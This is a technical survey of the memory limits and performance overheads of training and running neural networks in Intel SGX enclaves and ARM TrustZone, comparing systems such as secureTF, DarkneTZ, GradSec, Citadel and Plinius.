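*Privado* (2018), a study of inference in SGX, also suggests that part of the factor of 2.9 may have come from the adapted software. Five of its eleven networks fitted within 90 MB, and all five ran slightly faster inside an enclave, with encryption active, than outside, because Intel's development kit had a faster routine for allocating memory. These runs classified single images on one processor core, so they do not rule out a large slowdown when training on eight cores.

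*Privado* also shows the effect of batch size alone. SqueezeNet, a small network that needs 48 MB for one image, ran faster inside the enclave than outside when it processed one image at a time. With three images at a time, it used more than 90 MB and ran slower inside than outside.

### secureTF and inference

*SECURETF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of inference and training on this hardware. Its system, secureTF, runs existing TensorFlow programs in SGX enclaves without changes. It builds on SCONE, a framework that passes the program's requests to the operating system without leaving the enclave each time. secureTF also encrypts the program's files and network connections. Four companies or institutions were using it at the time.

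Quoc and colleagues ran most tests in two modes. Hardware mode used real SGX enclaves with about 94 MB of usable memory. Simulation mode ran the same software with SGX turned off, which removed the memory limit and memory encryption. The ratio between the two modes' results measures the overhead of the hardware protection separately from that of the added software.

The inference tests used TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version for phones and other small devices, to classify one image at a time on a desktop processor. Results were averaged over 1,000 runs. Simulation mode was about 5% slower than unprotected TensorFlow Lite. Hardware mode took 1.39 times as long as simulation mode for a 42 MB model, 1.14 times as long for a 91 MB model and 1.12 times as long for a 163 MB model. Encrypting the files as well added less than 1%. These modest overheads support the view that SGX was practical for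 inference.

In tests by Quoc and colleagues, classifying 800 images became faster with up to four processor cores, but going to eight brought no further improvement in hardware mode because the program then needed more memory than the EPC had. Adding machines worked better because each had its own EPC, and the time fell from 1,180 seconds on one machine to 403 on three.

### Why the smallest model had the highest overhead

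The 42 MB model had the highest overhead, though it should have had the lowest if model size determined the amount of paging. Quoc and colleagues do not explain this result.

The measurements in *Privado* offer an explanation. It recorded how much memory each network used while running and how many page faults it caused per second of normal computing time. Two of its networks have counterparts in secureTF:

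| Network | File size in secureTF | Hardware mode against simulation mode | Memory in use in *Privado* | Page faults per second in *Privado* | Overhead in *Privado* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 42 MB | 1.39 times | 547 MB | 44,439 | 83% |
| Inception-v3 | 91 MB | 1.14 times | 391 MB | 14,935 | 32% |
| Inception-v4 | 163 MB | 1.12 times | not tested | not tested | not tested |

DenseNet has few weights but many layers, and each layer uses the outputs of many earlier ones, so it needs a lot of memory for activations. It also does less arithmetic than Inception-v3, so it has more page faults per second of computation. In both studies, its overhead was two to three times that of Inception-v3.

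Six networks in *Privado* exceeded the EPC, and dividing each one's extra running time by its number of page faults gives 14 to 31 microseconds per fault. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' figure of 64,000 cycles per fault, which is 19 microseconds at 3.4 GHz, the speed of a similar desktop processor. Page faults can therefore account for most of the overhead of inference, even though the size of the model file does not predict that overhead.

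AlexNet had the highest overhead, 90%, although it used only 258 MB, less than half as much as DenseNet. Most of its weights are in fully connected layers, so the program loads many pages and does little computation on each.

The explanation is well supported for DenseNet and Inception-v3, although *Privado* used different software from secureTF, which may have managed memory differently. Nobody has published the corresponding fault counts for Inception-v4. Inception-v4 does more arithmetic per image than Inception-v3, which would help keep its overhead low, but this is a guess.

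### The size of the training software

TensorFlow Lite runs only the forward pass, so training in secureTF requires the full version of TensorFlow. Its program file is 87.4 MB, compared with 1.9 MB for TensorFlow Lite. If all 87.4 MB were in the EPC at once, less than 7 MB would remain for weights and activations.

When Quoc and colleagues ran Inception-v3 in hardware mode, classifying an image took 49.8 seconds with full TensorFlow and 0.7 seconds with TensorFlow Lite. They attribute the 71-fold difference to the size of the program file.

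At 19 microseconds per fault, the 49 extra seconds correspond to 2.6 million faults. The program file and the model together fill only about 44,000 pages, so the system would have had to load each page about 60 times to classify a single image. That much paging would be very unusual, but it can happen when a program keeps alternating between code and data that do not fit together. Some of the difference may come from TensorFlow itself, for example from preparing the model before the first image, but Quoc and colleagues give no time for full TensorFlow outside an enclave.

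The software was still an obstacle to training. Developers could reduce the memory needed for inference by switching to a smaller program, but training required the large one, which took up memory before any weights were loaded. The large program also took longer to load because SGX has to measure every page of a new enclave. According to Intel's performance guide, the processor measures each page in 16 pieces of 256 bytes, so the time to create an enclave grows with its size.

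### Training on three machines

Quoc and colleagues tested training on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. They used batches of 100 images and up to three servers, each with a four-core Xeon processor and a 1 Gb/s network connection. The servers exchanged results during training, and secureTF encrypted this traffic.

Two servers trained 1.96 times as fast as one, and three trained 2.57 times as fast. But with all protections on, training took roughly 14 times as long as with ordinary TensorFlow on the same servers. Quoc and colleagues concluded that inference in SGX was practical, but that secure training of deep networks was "not feasible" on this hardware. They attributed this to the 94 MB limit and expected larger protected memories to help.

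Their own tests in simulation mode show that the memory limit was only part of the problem. With no limit at all, training was still 6 times slower than ordinary TensorFlow when the network traffic was encrypted, and 2.3 times slower when it was not. If the costs multiply, the factor of 14 breaks down as follows:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| SCONE and the other added software | 2.3 |
| Encrypting network traffic | 6 ÷ 2.3 = 2.6 |
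| SGX hardware, including paging and memory encryption | 14 ÷ 6 = 2.3 |

Paging thus slowed training by a factor of at most 2.3. Even with unlimited protected memory, the same software would have taken six times as long as ordinary training.

Quoc and colleagues traced the first factor to a fault in how SCONE scheduled its work, and they report that a later version fixed it. *SGX-LKL* supports the idea that this slowdown was avoidable. It also trained with TensorFlow on several machines with similar Xeon processors, in a software mode that avoided the EPC limit. Training was only 3% slower than with ordinary TensorFlow when four machines did the training without network encryption. If a repaired SCONE did equally well, secureTF's total would fall from 14 to about 6.

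Network encryption slowed both systems considerably. In *SGX-LKL*, it reduced training speed to 52% of normal. Sending data at a constant rate, so that the amount of traffic revealed nothing to an observer, reduced it to 34%.

The way secureTF handled its connections seems a likelier cause of its overhead than the encryption itself, which probably did not account for all of it. Quoc and colleagues state that the processor's encryption instructions can handle up to 4 GB per second, about 32 times what their network could carry. Better software might have reduced the overhead from handling connections.

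The compiler may also have slowed some systems. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) found that training slowed as more of a network's layers ran inside an enclave. Its tentative explanation is that a compiler option for faster arithmetic had no effect on enclave code.

### Was training infeasible?

The 14-fold slowdown is weak evidence that training was infeasible. It came partly from a software fault and partly from network encryption, which training on one machine does not need. Even so, a run that normally takes one hour would take 14 hours at that rate, which a hospital with a small model and sensitive records might accept.

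The conclusion is stronger for larger networks. MNIST is one of the lightest tasks in machine learning, with images of only 28 × 28 pixels. Quoc and colleagues do not describe the network they trained, but networks for this task are usually small, so the experiment probably needed little EPC beyond what TensorFlow itself used. Zhang and colleagues reached a factor of 17 on a single machine with almost twice as much EPC and no network encryption, just by using a larger batch. Developers could reduce paging by changing how the program used memory, but they could not fit gigabytes of training state in 94 MB.

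Some users of secureTF avoided the problem with federated learning. A group of hospitals that wanted a shared model for diagnosing brain tumours trained models locally and used SGX enclaves only to combine them, which takes far less computation than training.

All of these factors compare running inside an enclave with running outside it on the same processor. Most people who trained sizeable networks already used GPUs, which first-generation SGX could not protect, so moving to an enclave also meant giving up much faster hardware.

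## ARM TrustZone: a small fixed share of a device's memory

Most devices with ARM's TrustZone give the secure world even less memory than early SGX had, and they may not page automatically when a program needs more. Researchers who train models with TrustZone have therefore mostly kept a few sensitive layers in the secure world and run the rest of the network outside it.

### How the chip separates the two worlds

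Each memory access on a TrustZone processor carries an extra bit that marks it as secure or non-secure. An address space controller blocks non-secure accesses to protected regions, while the secure world can reach all memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with eight such regions, each of which must be contiguous in physical memory. The controller also checks devices that read memory directly, and a second controller stops the normal world from operating any device marked as secure.

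TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It therefore has none of the counters and integrity checks that slow down SGX, but someone with physical access to the memory chips could read their contents.

ARM's microcontrollers have their own version of TrustZone. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), secure software marks the memory regions when the chip starts and can change some of them later.

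### A call into the secure world

A trusted application acts as a service for programs in the normal world. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) and OP-TEE's *Core*, part of the documentation of an open-source operating system for the secure world, describe how a call works:

1. A program in the normal world opens a session with the trusted application and puts its data in a shared buffer, a piece of normal memory that both worlds can read.
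2. The normal world executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call, which passes control to the secure monitor.
3. The monitor saves the normal world's registers and restores those of the secure world.
4. OP-TEE assigns a thread to the request and runs the function.
5. OP-TEE makes a monitor call of its own, and the monitor swaps the registers back.

If an interrupt meant for Linux arrives during a call into the secure world, OP-TEE suspends the thread handling the call and resumes it only when Linux calls again. A training step in the secure world therefore depends on the untrusted system for processor time. Each switch between the worlds also takes time, so a neural network split between them runs faster if data cross the boundary only once in each direction.

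### Why the secure share is small

Device makers usually fix the secure regions at boot because a large unbroken stretch of memory is hard to find later. As a device runs, its free memory becomes scattered, and the operating system has to move other data to make room. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on a board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use. Allocating 8 GB in one stretch took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

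A large permanent reserve would avoid the delay but leave less memory for everything else. Wu and colleagues found that a phone with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB right after it started. When they reserved 8 GB of their board's memory for the secure world, a database in the normal world handled 883 transactions per second instead of 1,546. Traditional uses of TrustZone, such as managing keys, need little memory, so a small reserve was enough for them.

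### Why the published sizes differ

In *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) state that trusted applications can use only 3 to 5 MB, and attribute the limit to the high cost of secure memory. In *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), one board had 16 MB of secure memory, of which the trusted application could use 14 MB, and another had 5 MB. *ShadowNet* (2020) gives 32 MB as an example of what OP-TEE usually reserves.

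These figures depend on how each device was configured, and the TrustZone architecture itself does not impose a limit of a few megabytes. In OP-TEE's *Porting guidelines*, the size is a constant that developers set when they build the software for a board. Apache Teaclave's *Expanding TA Secure Memory on QEMUv8* reports raising the memory for trusted applications on an emulated board from 7 to 27 MB by changing firmware and configuration, because some example programs needed about 18 MB. Ait Messaoud and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 3B+, while Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, had 16 MB on the closely related Raspberry Pi 3 Model B.

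Cost matters most when the secure memory is on the processor chip itself. The OP-TEE project considers on-chip memory safer than separate memory chips, which can be attacked in more ways. But the amount of on-chip memory available ranges from a few kilobytes to a little over 512 KB, which may be too little even for the secure operating system.

### What happens when the memory runs out

SGX has hardware instructions for secure paging, so an enclave too big for protected memory still runs, though slowly. TrustZone has no equivalent, so if a trusted application requests more memory than the secure world has left, the request normally fails.

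OP-TEE includes an optional pager, which mainly lets the secure operating system run in a small on-chip memory, as STMicroelectronics documents for its STM32MP15 chips. The pager keeps the remaining 4 KB pages in a larger memory and checks each page's hash when loading it back. Developers can extend paging to trusted applications with another setting. The systems for training with TrustZone instead limit the number of layers in the secure world so that everything fits.

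### DarkneTZ: hiding the last layers

DarkneTZ runs the first layers of a network in the normal world and the last ones in the secure world. A training step goes as follows:

- The normal world runs the forward pass through its layers and puts the last activations in a shared buffer.
- The secure world runs the remaining layers, receives the right answer from the normal world and computes the loss.
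- The secure world runs the backward pass through its own layers, updates their weights and hands a gradient back.
- The normal world uses this gradient to finish the backward pass and update its own weights.

The design is meant to stop membership inference attacks, which reveal whether a record was in the training set. Mo and colleagues assume that a company has trained the model on private data and put it on a device whose user or operating system may be hostile. Training on the device therefore fine-tunes the already trained model, and the company has to protect the original training by other means.

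Mo and colleagues used a HiKey 960 board with 4 GB of ordinary memory and slowed its fastest cores from 2.4 to 0.9 GHz to keep overheating from distorting the results. They measured training and inference with AlexNet and VGG-7, an eight-layer network much smaller than VGG-16, on images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. In six larger networks, hiding only the last layer during inference increased processor time by less than 2%.

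The attacker in these tests could see the activations, gradients and loss of every layer outside the secure world. The attack on AlexNet, trained on a standard set of small images in 100 classes called CIFAR-100, was right about 84.7% of the records it identified as training data. Hiding the last layer in the secure world reduced this to 51.1%, about as good as guessing. For a network with 110 layers, the figure fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers made little difference, probably because early layers learn general features such as colours, while late ones learn details specific to the training images.

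### The cost of DarkneTZ

The overhead in processor time was very different for training and inference:

| Work | Last layer hidden | As many layers hidden as fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | negligible | up to 10% |
| Single inference | about 3% | up to 10 times as long |

The 3% overhead in the summary of *DarkneTZ* comes from inference and the 10% from training. Inference with the secure memory full was far slower because Mo and colleagues timed one classification from a cold start, which included loading the secure world's libraries, starting the trusted application and allocating its memory. Further classifications had no extra overhead while the model stayed loaded.

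Part of the training overhead came from Darknet, the software library DarkneTZ builds on. Darknet's pooling and dropout layers, which have no weights, work directly on the previous layer's output, so moving one into the secure world meant copying the previous layer there as well.

The 10% overhead is weak evidence about training a whole network in TrustZone, because most of the computation stayed in the normal world and the comparison was with the same slowed processor, without a GPU. The 2019 forerunner had overheads under 2%, but it fine-tuned a much smaller version of VGG-7. On the board with 5 MB of secure memory, an output layer for 1,000 classes alone took up 4 MB.

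### Federated learning: choosing layers by attack

Ait Messaoud and colleagues also hide layers in the secure world, but during federated learning. They consider an attacker who controls the normal world of one of the participating devices and watches the training. Their system, GradSec, extends DarkneTZ so that the hidden layers need not be next to each other. They tested it against three attacks:

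- Reconstruction adjusts a random image until it produces the same gradients as the real one. It relies mostly on early layers.
- Membership inference relies mostly on late layers.
- Property inference looks for a trait of the people in the data, such as gender. It compares gradients from many rounds of training and uses all the layers.

Hiding the same one or two layers in every round did not stop property inference, whichever layers were chosen, so GradSec changes which pair of neighbouring layers it hides from round to round. The server sets how often each pair is hidden.

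Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with LeNet-5, a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. A round of training without protection took 2.2 seconds.

| Attack | Layers in the secure world | Extra time per round | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 2 | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Membership inference | 5 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
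| Both | 2 and 5 | 235% | 1.27 MB |
| Both, using DarkneTZ | 2 to 5 | 266% | 1.84 MB |
| Property inference | a changing pair | 58% | up to 1.69 MB |

The 212% overhead comes almost entirely from allocating secure memory, not from arithmetic. Allocating memory for layer 5, which has 76,800 weights, took 4.7 of the round's 6.9 seconds. Without the allocation, the round would have been only about 1% slower than normal. The reported allocation times work out to between 60 and 100 microseconds per weight for layers 1, 2 and 5, which is so slow that the software is a more likely cause than the memory itself. Longer rounds would reduce the percentage overhead, because the allocation happens only once per round.

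The protection was also weaker than DarkneTZ's results suggest. Ait Messaoud and colleagues scored the membership and property attacks on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack. Hiding the last layer of LeNet-5 lowered the membership inference score only from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding three more layers made little difference. For AlexNet, hiding all three fully connected layers lowered it from 0.79 to 0.59. Property inference fell from 0.99 to 0.78, so the attack still worked much of the time. The two studies used different networks and measures, but hiding the last layer is evidently not a reliable defence for every network.

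These scores come from a simulation in which Ait Messaoud and colleagues deleted the hidden layers' gradients from the attacker's data. A real attacker might also find leaks in the secure world's software or timing.

### What the normal world can still see

The normal world sees the weights, activations and gradients of every layer that it runs. It can also work out gradients that the software never shows it. Under plain SGD, an attacker who knows a layer's weights before and after an update can calculate

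gradient = (old weights − new weights) / learning rate.

The attacker can also compute a layer's gradients the way the backward pass does, by multiplying the layer's input activations by the gradient of its output. To hide one layer's gradients, GradSec therefore has to keep the layer's weights, inputs, outputs and output gradient in secure memory, along with all the computations that use them.

Some data must still cross the boundary. In DarkneTZ, the normal world sends activations to the first hidden layer and receives a gradient back. It also holds the training images and their labels.

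GradSec encrypts the training data in storage, but this helps little while layer 1 runs in the normal world, because that layer takes the image as input. An attacker who can read all normal memory could presumably copy the image from there instead of reconstructing it from gradients. Hiding a few layers can therefore make it harder to learn about data from a model, but it does not keep a user's data secret from a compromised phone.

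An alternative is to train every layer in the secure world, one at a time. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes how PPFL, another federated-learning system, does this to stay within the memory limit. PPFL trains each layer until it stops improving before moving to the next, so the secure world never holds the training state of the whole network. Ait Messaoud and colleagues point out that training layers in sequence takes much longer.

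### Using the phone's GPU

TrustZone can reserve a GPU for the secure world, which SGX cannot do, but the GPU's software is difficult to include. Park and Lin (2021), in *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone*, note that one component for ARM's Mali GPUs is a 48 MB program that depends on a full operating system. The program is larger than many secure worlds, and its known vulnerabilities would weaken the secure world's protection.

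CODY records what the GPU software does and replays it later. A cloud server runs the software but has no GPU. Each time the software tries to use a GPU, the server forwards the request to the secure world on the phone, which passes it to the phone's GPU and returns the response. The server logs these exchanges and signs the recording. The secure world can then repeat the same sequence on new data with a program of only 30 KB. The model's weights and inputs stay on the phone because recording does not require them.

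Recording took 18 seconds on average over a simulated Wi-Fi connection, and each network needs to be recorded only once per device. When Park and Lin replayed six image networks, each took between 68% less and 3% more time than it did running normally on the GPU. Replay was often faster because it skipped the large software stack.

All of these tests ran inference. Replay requires a fixed sequence of GPU jobs, which a training step with a constant batch size also has, so the method could in principle work for training, but Park and Lin did not try this. Training would also need more secure memory, and on their board they already had to reserve the GPU's memory permanently because the manufacturer had not published how to control its protection.

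### Gigabytes of secure memory

Recent systems for language models give the secure world gigabytes of memory on demand. Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM runs Llama 3 8B, which takes 8 GB at one byte per weight, in the secure world of a small development board. It extends a secure memory region step by step and loads the weights in the order the layers use them, so the processor can start computing before the whole model is loaded. It also uses the board's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component for neural-network arithmetic. The normal world schedules the NPU's work, and a small driver in the secure world launches the protected jobs. The first token took 5% to 28% longer on average than in a similar normal-world system, depending on the model and test, and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly.

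FlexServe can use memory pages that are not next to each other. A small trusted program beneath the normal operating system hides individual pages from that system and returns them when other applications need space. Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach because the extra address translation slowed ordinary applications by 2% on average, and because it does not stop devices from reading the pages directly. In FlexServe, Wu and colleagues address these objections by turning the translation off when no protected task is running and by checking devices' memory access. On average, FlexServe produced the first token ten times as fast as a basic TrustZone version that used only the processor.

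ARM's Confidential Compute Architecture adds protected virtual machines, called realms, alongside TrustZone. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) considers realms promising for on-device models because they can receive memory more flexibly than TrustZone's secure world. It tested realms in a simulation of the architecture, so its results are weak evidence of how fast real chips would be.

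### Training on phones

TZ-LLM and FlexServe only run inference, and the memory they obtain would not be enough for ordinary training of the same models. Training a model with 8 billion weights using Adam takes 128 GB, not counting activations, while Wang and colleagues put the memory limit for current smartphones at 24 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and needs weight gradients and optimizer state only for the small matrices it adds and trains.

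Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a phone's NPU for LoRA training in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*. The NPU's inference interface cannot compute the gradients that each layer passes to the previous one, so they wrote their own routines to do this. The LoRA matrices and the optimizer stay on the main processor. The system does not use TrustZone. A protected version would have to run these routines as secure NPU jobs and fit both the activations and the model in secure memory.

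## Making the work fit into a small SGX enclave

Researchers tried to reduce secure paging in SGX enclaves with software that cut layers into slices, spread the work over several enclaves, kept a copy of the model elsewhere, or moved most of the training out of the enclave. These methods brought inference close to normal speed. For training, each method reduced only part of the memory use or protected only part of the work.

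### Cutting layers into slices

Darknet enlarges a convolutional layer's input into a matrix and rereads the whole matrix for every row of the output. If the matrix is even slightly larger than the EPC, the program keeps accessing pages that the system has just evicted. Truong and colleagues measured this on a layer of VGG-16 whose matrix takes 31 MB. In an enclave with 28 MB of protected memory, the layer caused 1.8 million evictions and took 17.6 seconds. With 56 MB and a second processor core, it caused about 4,900 evictions and took 1.1 seconds.

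Their remedy is to build the matrix for only a few rows of the image at a time, compute the matching rows of the output, and reuse the memory for the next slice. The enclave then needs room for one slice and the layer's weights. This reduced the layer's time in the 28 MB enclave to 0.29 seconds, less than the 0.42 seconds the unsliced layer took outside the enclave.

Occlumency, an earlier inference system, slices by channel instead. A channel is one of the stacked images that make up a layer's input, such as the red part of a photograph. Every channel contributes to the whole output, so the output has to stay in the enclave, but the enclave can load the weights piece by piece. Slicing by rows therefore suits early layers, which have large outputs, and slicing by channel suits late ones, which have many weights. Truong and colleagues enlarged VGG-16 until some layers had outputs or weights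 bigger than the enclave. To avoid constant paging, the enlarged network needed at least 68 MB with row slicing alone and 50 MB with channel slicing alone, but only 28 MB with the better method for each layer.

Slicing does not help fully connected layers, because the program has to load all their weights anyway. The first such layer in VGG-16 took 0.03 seconds outside the enclave and 1.13 seconds inside, where loading 392 MB of weights took nearly all the time. Truong and colleagues stored these weights as 16-bit numbers, which halved the data to load, or compressed them further. Compressing them to 5/32 of their original size lowered the network's accuracy only from 70.4% to 70.2%.

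The whole network took the following times to classify one image:

| Protected memory | Virtual cores | Outside the enclave | Inside, unmodified | Inside, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MB | 1 | 3.17 s | 84.6 s | 3.47 s (1.09 times) |
| 56 MB | 2 | 1.86 s | 28.6 s | 2.43 s (1.31 times) |
| 112 MB | 4 | 1.11 s | 11.3 s | 1.87 s (1.68 times) |
| 168 MB | 8 | 0.81 s | 4.4 s | 1.67 s (2.06 times) |

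The remaining slowdown is larger in the bigger enclaves because they come with more cores, which speed up the arithmetic but hardly speed up page loading.

### What a backward pass undoes

These results are for inference only. Slicing could in principle work for training too, because the gradient of a convolutional layer's weights is a sum over positions in the image, which can be computed slice by slice. The enclave would also need room for the gradient, which is as large as the weights. The bigger problem is that training must keep each slice's output until the backward pass, so the activations would still take up memory even though slicing removes the enlarged matrix.

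Reusing memory between layers runs into the same problem. Vessels, another inference system that Truong and colleagues describe, sets aside one pool of memory and keeps in it only the data it currently needs. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) found that, during training, such reuse reduced the memory for intermediate results in image networks only by a factor of two to three, and that this memory still grew with every layer.

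Compressing the weights does not carry over to training either, because they change at every step.

Another option is to leave some layers outside the enclave, as researchers have done on phones. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* keeps only the first layers inside an SGX enclave during training. The overhead for an 18-layer network rose from 6% to 22% as more layers went into the enclave. As with TrustZone, the layers left outside have no protection.

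### Recomputing activations

Checkpointing, which recomputes activations instead of storing them all, could reduce what a training run keeps in the enclave. Chen and colleagues divide a network of *n* layers into *k* segments and store only the output of each segment. During the backward pass, they rerun one segment at a time to recover the activations inside it. If all layers are the same size, the memory required is proportional to

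*n*/*k* + *k*,

where the first term is the segment being rerun and the second is the stored outputs. The sum is smallest when *k* is the square root of *n*. A network of 100 layers then needs room for 20 layers' activations instead of 100.

Chen and colleagues found that the extra forward pass made each step take 30% longer on a GPU. The memory for a 1,000-layer image network fell from 48 GB to 7 GB.

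In an enclave, recomputing activations would avoid page faults, and a rough calculation suggests when this would be faster than paging. A 4 KB page holds 1,024 activations, and VGG-16 needs about 2,000 operations to compute each one, so recomputing a page takes roughly 2 million operations. At a four-core processor's peak of 500 billion operations per second, this takes 4 microseconds, compared with about 16 for a page fault. But Truong and colleagues' fastest run outside the enclave reached only about 38 billion operations per second, and at that speed recomputing a page takes 54 microseconds. Slow software would therefore run faster if it paged most of the activations instead of recomputing them.

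Some layers are worth recomputing even at the slower speed. The first layer of VGG-16 needs only 54 operations per activation, so recomputing a page of its output takes about 1.4 microseconds. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest discarding the results of operations that need little computation, such as pooling, and keeping those of convolutions. The time estimate excludes reloading the weights for the extra pass, which makes recomputation less attractive for layers with many weights.

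Recomputation also does not reduce the memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer state, which for VGG-16 trained with SGD with momentum is about 18 times the usable memory of an early enclave.

*Seculator* (2022), which proposes a secure processor for neural networks, argues that slicing and memory pools lose their value on newer servers with far larger enclaves. Recomputation, however, is also useful outside SGX and remains a standard method for training large language models on GPUs, as *A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) describes.

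### Citadel: one enclave per data owner

Zhang and colleagues designed Citadel for several data owners, such as hospitals, who want to train a company's model together on a rented cloud. The owners want to keep their records from the company and from each other, and the company wants to keep its model and training methods from them. Citadel divides the work among three kinds of enclave:

- Each data owner has a training enclave, which holds that owner's data and a copy of the model and computes gradients. The data owners can inspect its code, but the weights and settings arrive encrypted.
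- The model owner has an aggregator enclave, which adds up the gradients and updates the model. Its code stays secret because it contains the company's training methods.
- An admin enclave, whose code is public, schedules the work and produces random masks.

The masks protect each owner's data from the aggregator, which runs secret code that could try to reconstruct the data from that owner's gradients. Each training enclave adds a mask to its gradients before sending them, and all the masks sum to zero. Suppose three owners have gradients of 2, 5 and 1 for some weight, and receive the masks 7, −10 and 3. The aggregator sees 9, −5 and 4, which reveal nothing individually but add up to the correct total of 8. The admin enclave prepares the masks before training starts, so producing them does not delay training, and keeps them encrypted in ordinary storage.

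Instead of using masks, the training enclaves can add their gradients among themselves in a tree and send the aggregator only the total. With 32 training enclaves, this shortened each training step by 11% to 36%, because a single enclave no longer had to receive and add all 32 sets of gradients.

Zhang and colleagues ran up to 34 cloud machines, each with one enclave and 112 MB of EPC. They compared Citadel with the same programs running outside SGX:

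| Model | Weights | Slowdown, 4 training enclaves | Slowdown, 32 with masks | Slowdown, 32 with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 9,600 | 1.21 times | 1.19 times | 1.26 times |
| Handwritten digits | 887,500 | 1.15 times | 1.15 times | 1.17 times |
| AlexNet, small images | 1.25 million | 1.22 times | 1.24 times | 1.40 times |
| AlexNet, larger images | 15.9 million | 1.09 times | 1.73 times | 1.65 times |

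The largest model slowed down most as the number of enclaves grew. One set of its gradients takes 64 MB, so the aggregator's running total and a single incoming set together exceed the EPC.

These slowdowns are far smaller than the 17-fold slowdown the same team measured when training AlexNet in a single enclave, but the baselines differ. Citadel's baseline is an unprotected version that also adds masks and sends gradients over the network, so the comparison measures only the slowdown from SGX itself. Comparing Citadel's throughput with that of a single enclave is a fairer test of the design. With 32 training enclaves, Citadel processed 4.7 to 19.6 times as much data per second as a single enclave, but with four it was only slightly faster.

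Citadel supports training, but it divides the data rather than the model, so every training enclave still has to hold all the weights and their gradients. Zhang and colleagues mention splitting larger models across enclaves as a possible extension.

They also argue that a model owner cannot collude with some data owners to learn another's data, because this would require extra code in the enclaves, which the other owners would notice. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, state that Citadel does not protect against such collusion. This seems right, because the colluders have the model and their own data, so they could compute their own gradients outside the enclaves and subtract them from the total. If only one owner is honest, the remainder is that owner's gradient. Chen and colleagues' successor system, CITADEL++,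 adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn from the gradients, and it uses confidential virtual machines instead of small SGX enclaves.

### Serdab: one network across two enclaves

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) divides the model, but only for inference. It places the first layers of a network in an enclave on one computer and the rest in an enclave on another. The first enclave encrypts the activations from its last layer and sends them to the second. While the second enclave finishes one video frame, the first starts on the next.

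On 10,800 frames from surveillance cameras, two enclaves were 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as one. A speed-up of more than two is possible because each enclave holds fewer weights and so pages less. Even for a single frame, when the two computers don't work at the same time, the two enclaves' total computing time was less than that of one enclave for four of the five networks. The effect was strongest for AlexNet, the largest at 243 MB, and absent for SqueezeNet, which takes 5 MB. Encryption took less than 2.5 milliseconds per frame, while computation took between 1.1 and 7.2 seconds.

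In training, the first enclave would have to keep a frame's activations until the second enclave sent back a gradient, and each further frame in progress would add its own activations. Splitting the layers would still divide the weights and optimizer state between the enclaves, which Citadel does not do. But with 94 MB of usable memory per enclave, VGG-16 would need at least 18 enclaves for its weights and optimizer state alone.

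### Plinius: a copy of the model in persistent memory

*Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) uses persistent memory to protect training runs from interruptions. Persistent memory keeps its contents when the power fails, like a disk, but a program can read and write individual bytes, as in ordinary memory. Cloud providers sell spare capacity cheaply but can stop a job at any time, and a job that has not saved its progress has to start again.

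After every training step, the enclave encrypts the weights and writes them to persistent memory. The encrypted training data are stored there too, and the enclave decrypts one batch at a time. If the machine stops during a write, the previous complete copy of the weights is still available. After a crash, the enclave reads the weights back, decrypts them and continues from the last saved step.

No server in 2020 had both SGX and persistent memory, so Yuhala and colleagues used two machines and simulated the missing part on each. They compared Plinius with saving encrypted copies to a solid-state drive:

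| Machine | Model size | Saving | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SGX, simulated persistent memory | up to 78 MB | 3.5 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |
| Real SGX, simulated persistent memory | over 78 MB | 1.7 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| Simulated SGX, real persistent memory | all sizes | 3.2 times as fast | 3.7 times as fast |

Models larger than 78 MB did not fit in the EPC alongside the program and its buffers. Encryption made up 92% of the time to save these models, compared with 66% for smaller ones, because the enclave had to page in the weights before encrypting them.

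When Yuhala and colleagues saved the model during training, a 500-step run with nine random crashes followed almost the same course as one without crashes. With saving turned off, the run needed more than 1,000 steps in total because each crash reset the model.

None of this speeds up training. Decrypting the data made each step about 1.2 times slower, and Yuhala and colleagues report that training slows significantly for models larger than the EPC. The copy in persistent memory is in addition to the one in the enclave, so it does not free any protected memory.

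Plinius saved protected memory by using less software. Yuhala and colleagues adapted Darknet by hand and kept tasks that did not need protection, such as reading configuration files, outside the enclave. The whole program takes 3 MB, compared with 87.4 MB for the TensorFlow program in secureTF. For a small model, this leaves most of the EPC free for training.

### OLIVE: only the sum in the enclave

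*OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses an SGX enclave only for the server's part of federated learning, which is to combine the participants' updates. This takes far less memory than training because it involves no activations or backward pass. The method hides individual updates but not the model, since the participants receive it unencrypted and the server sees each new version.

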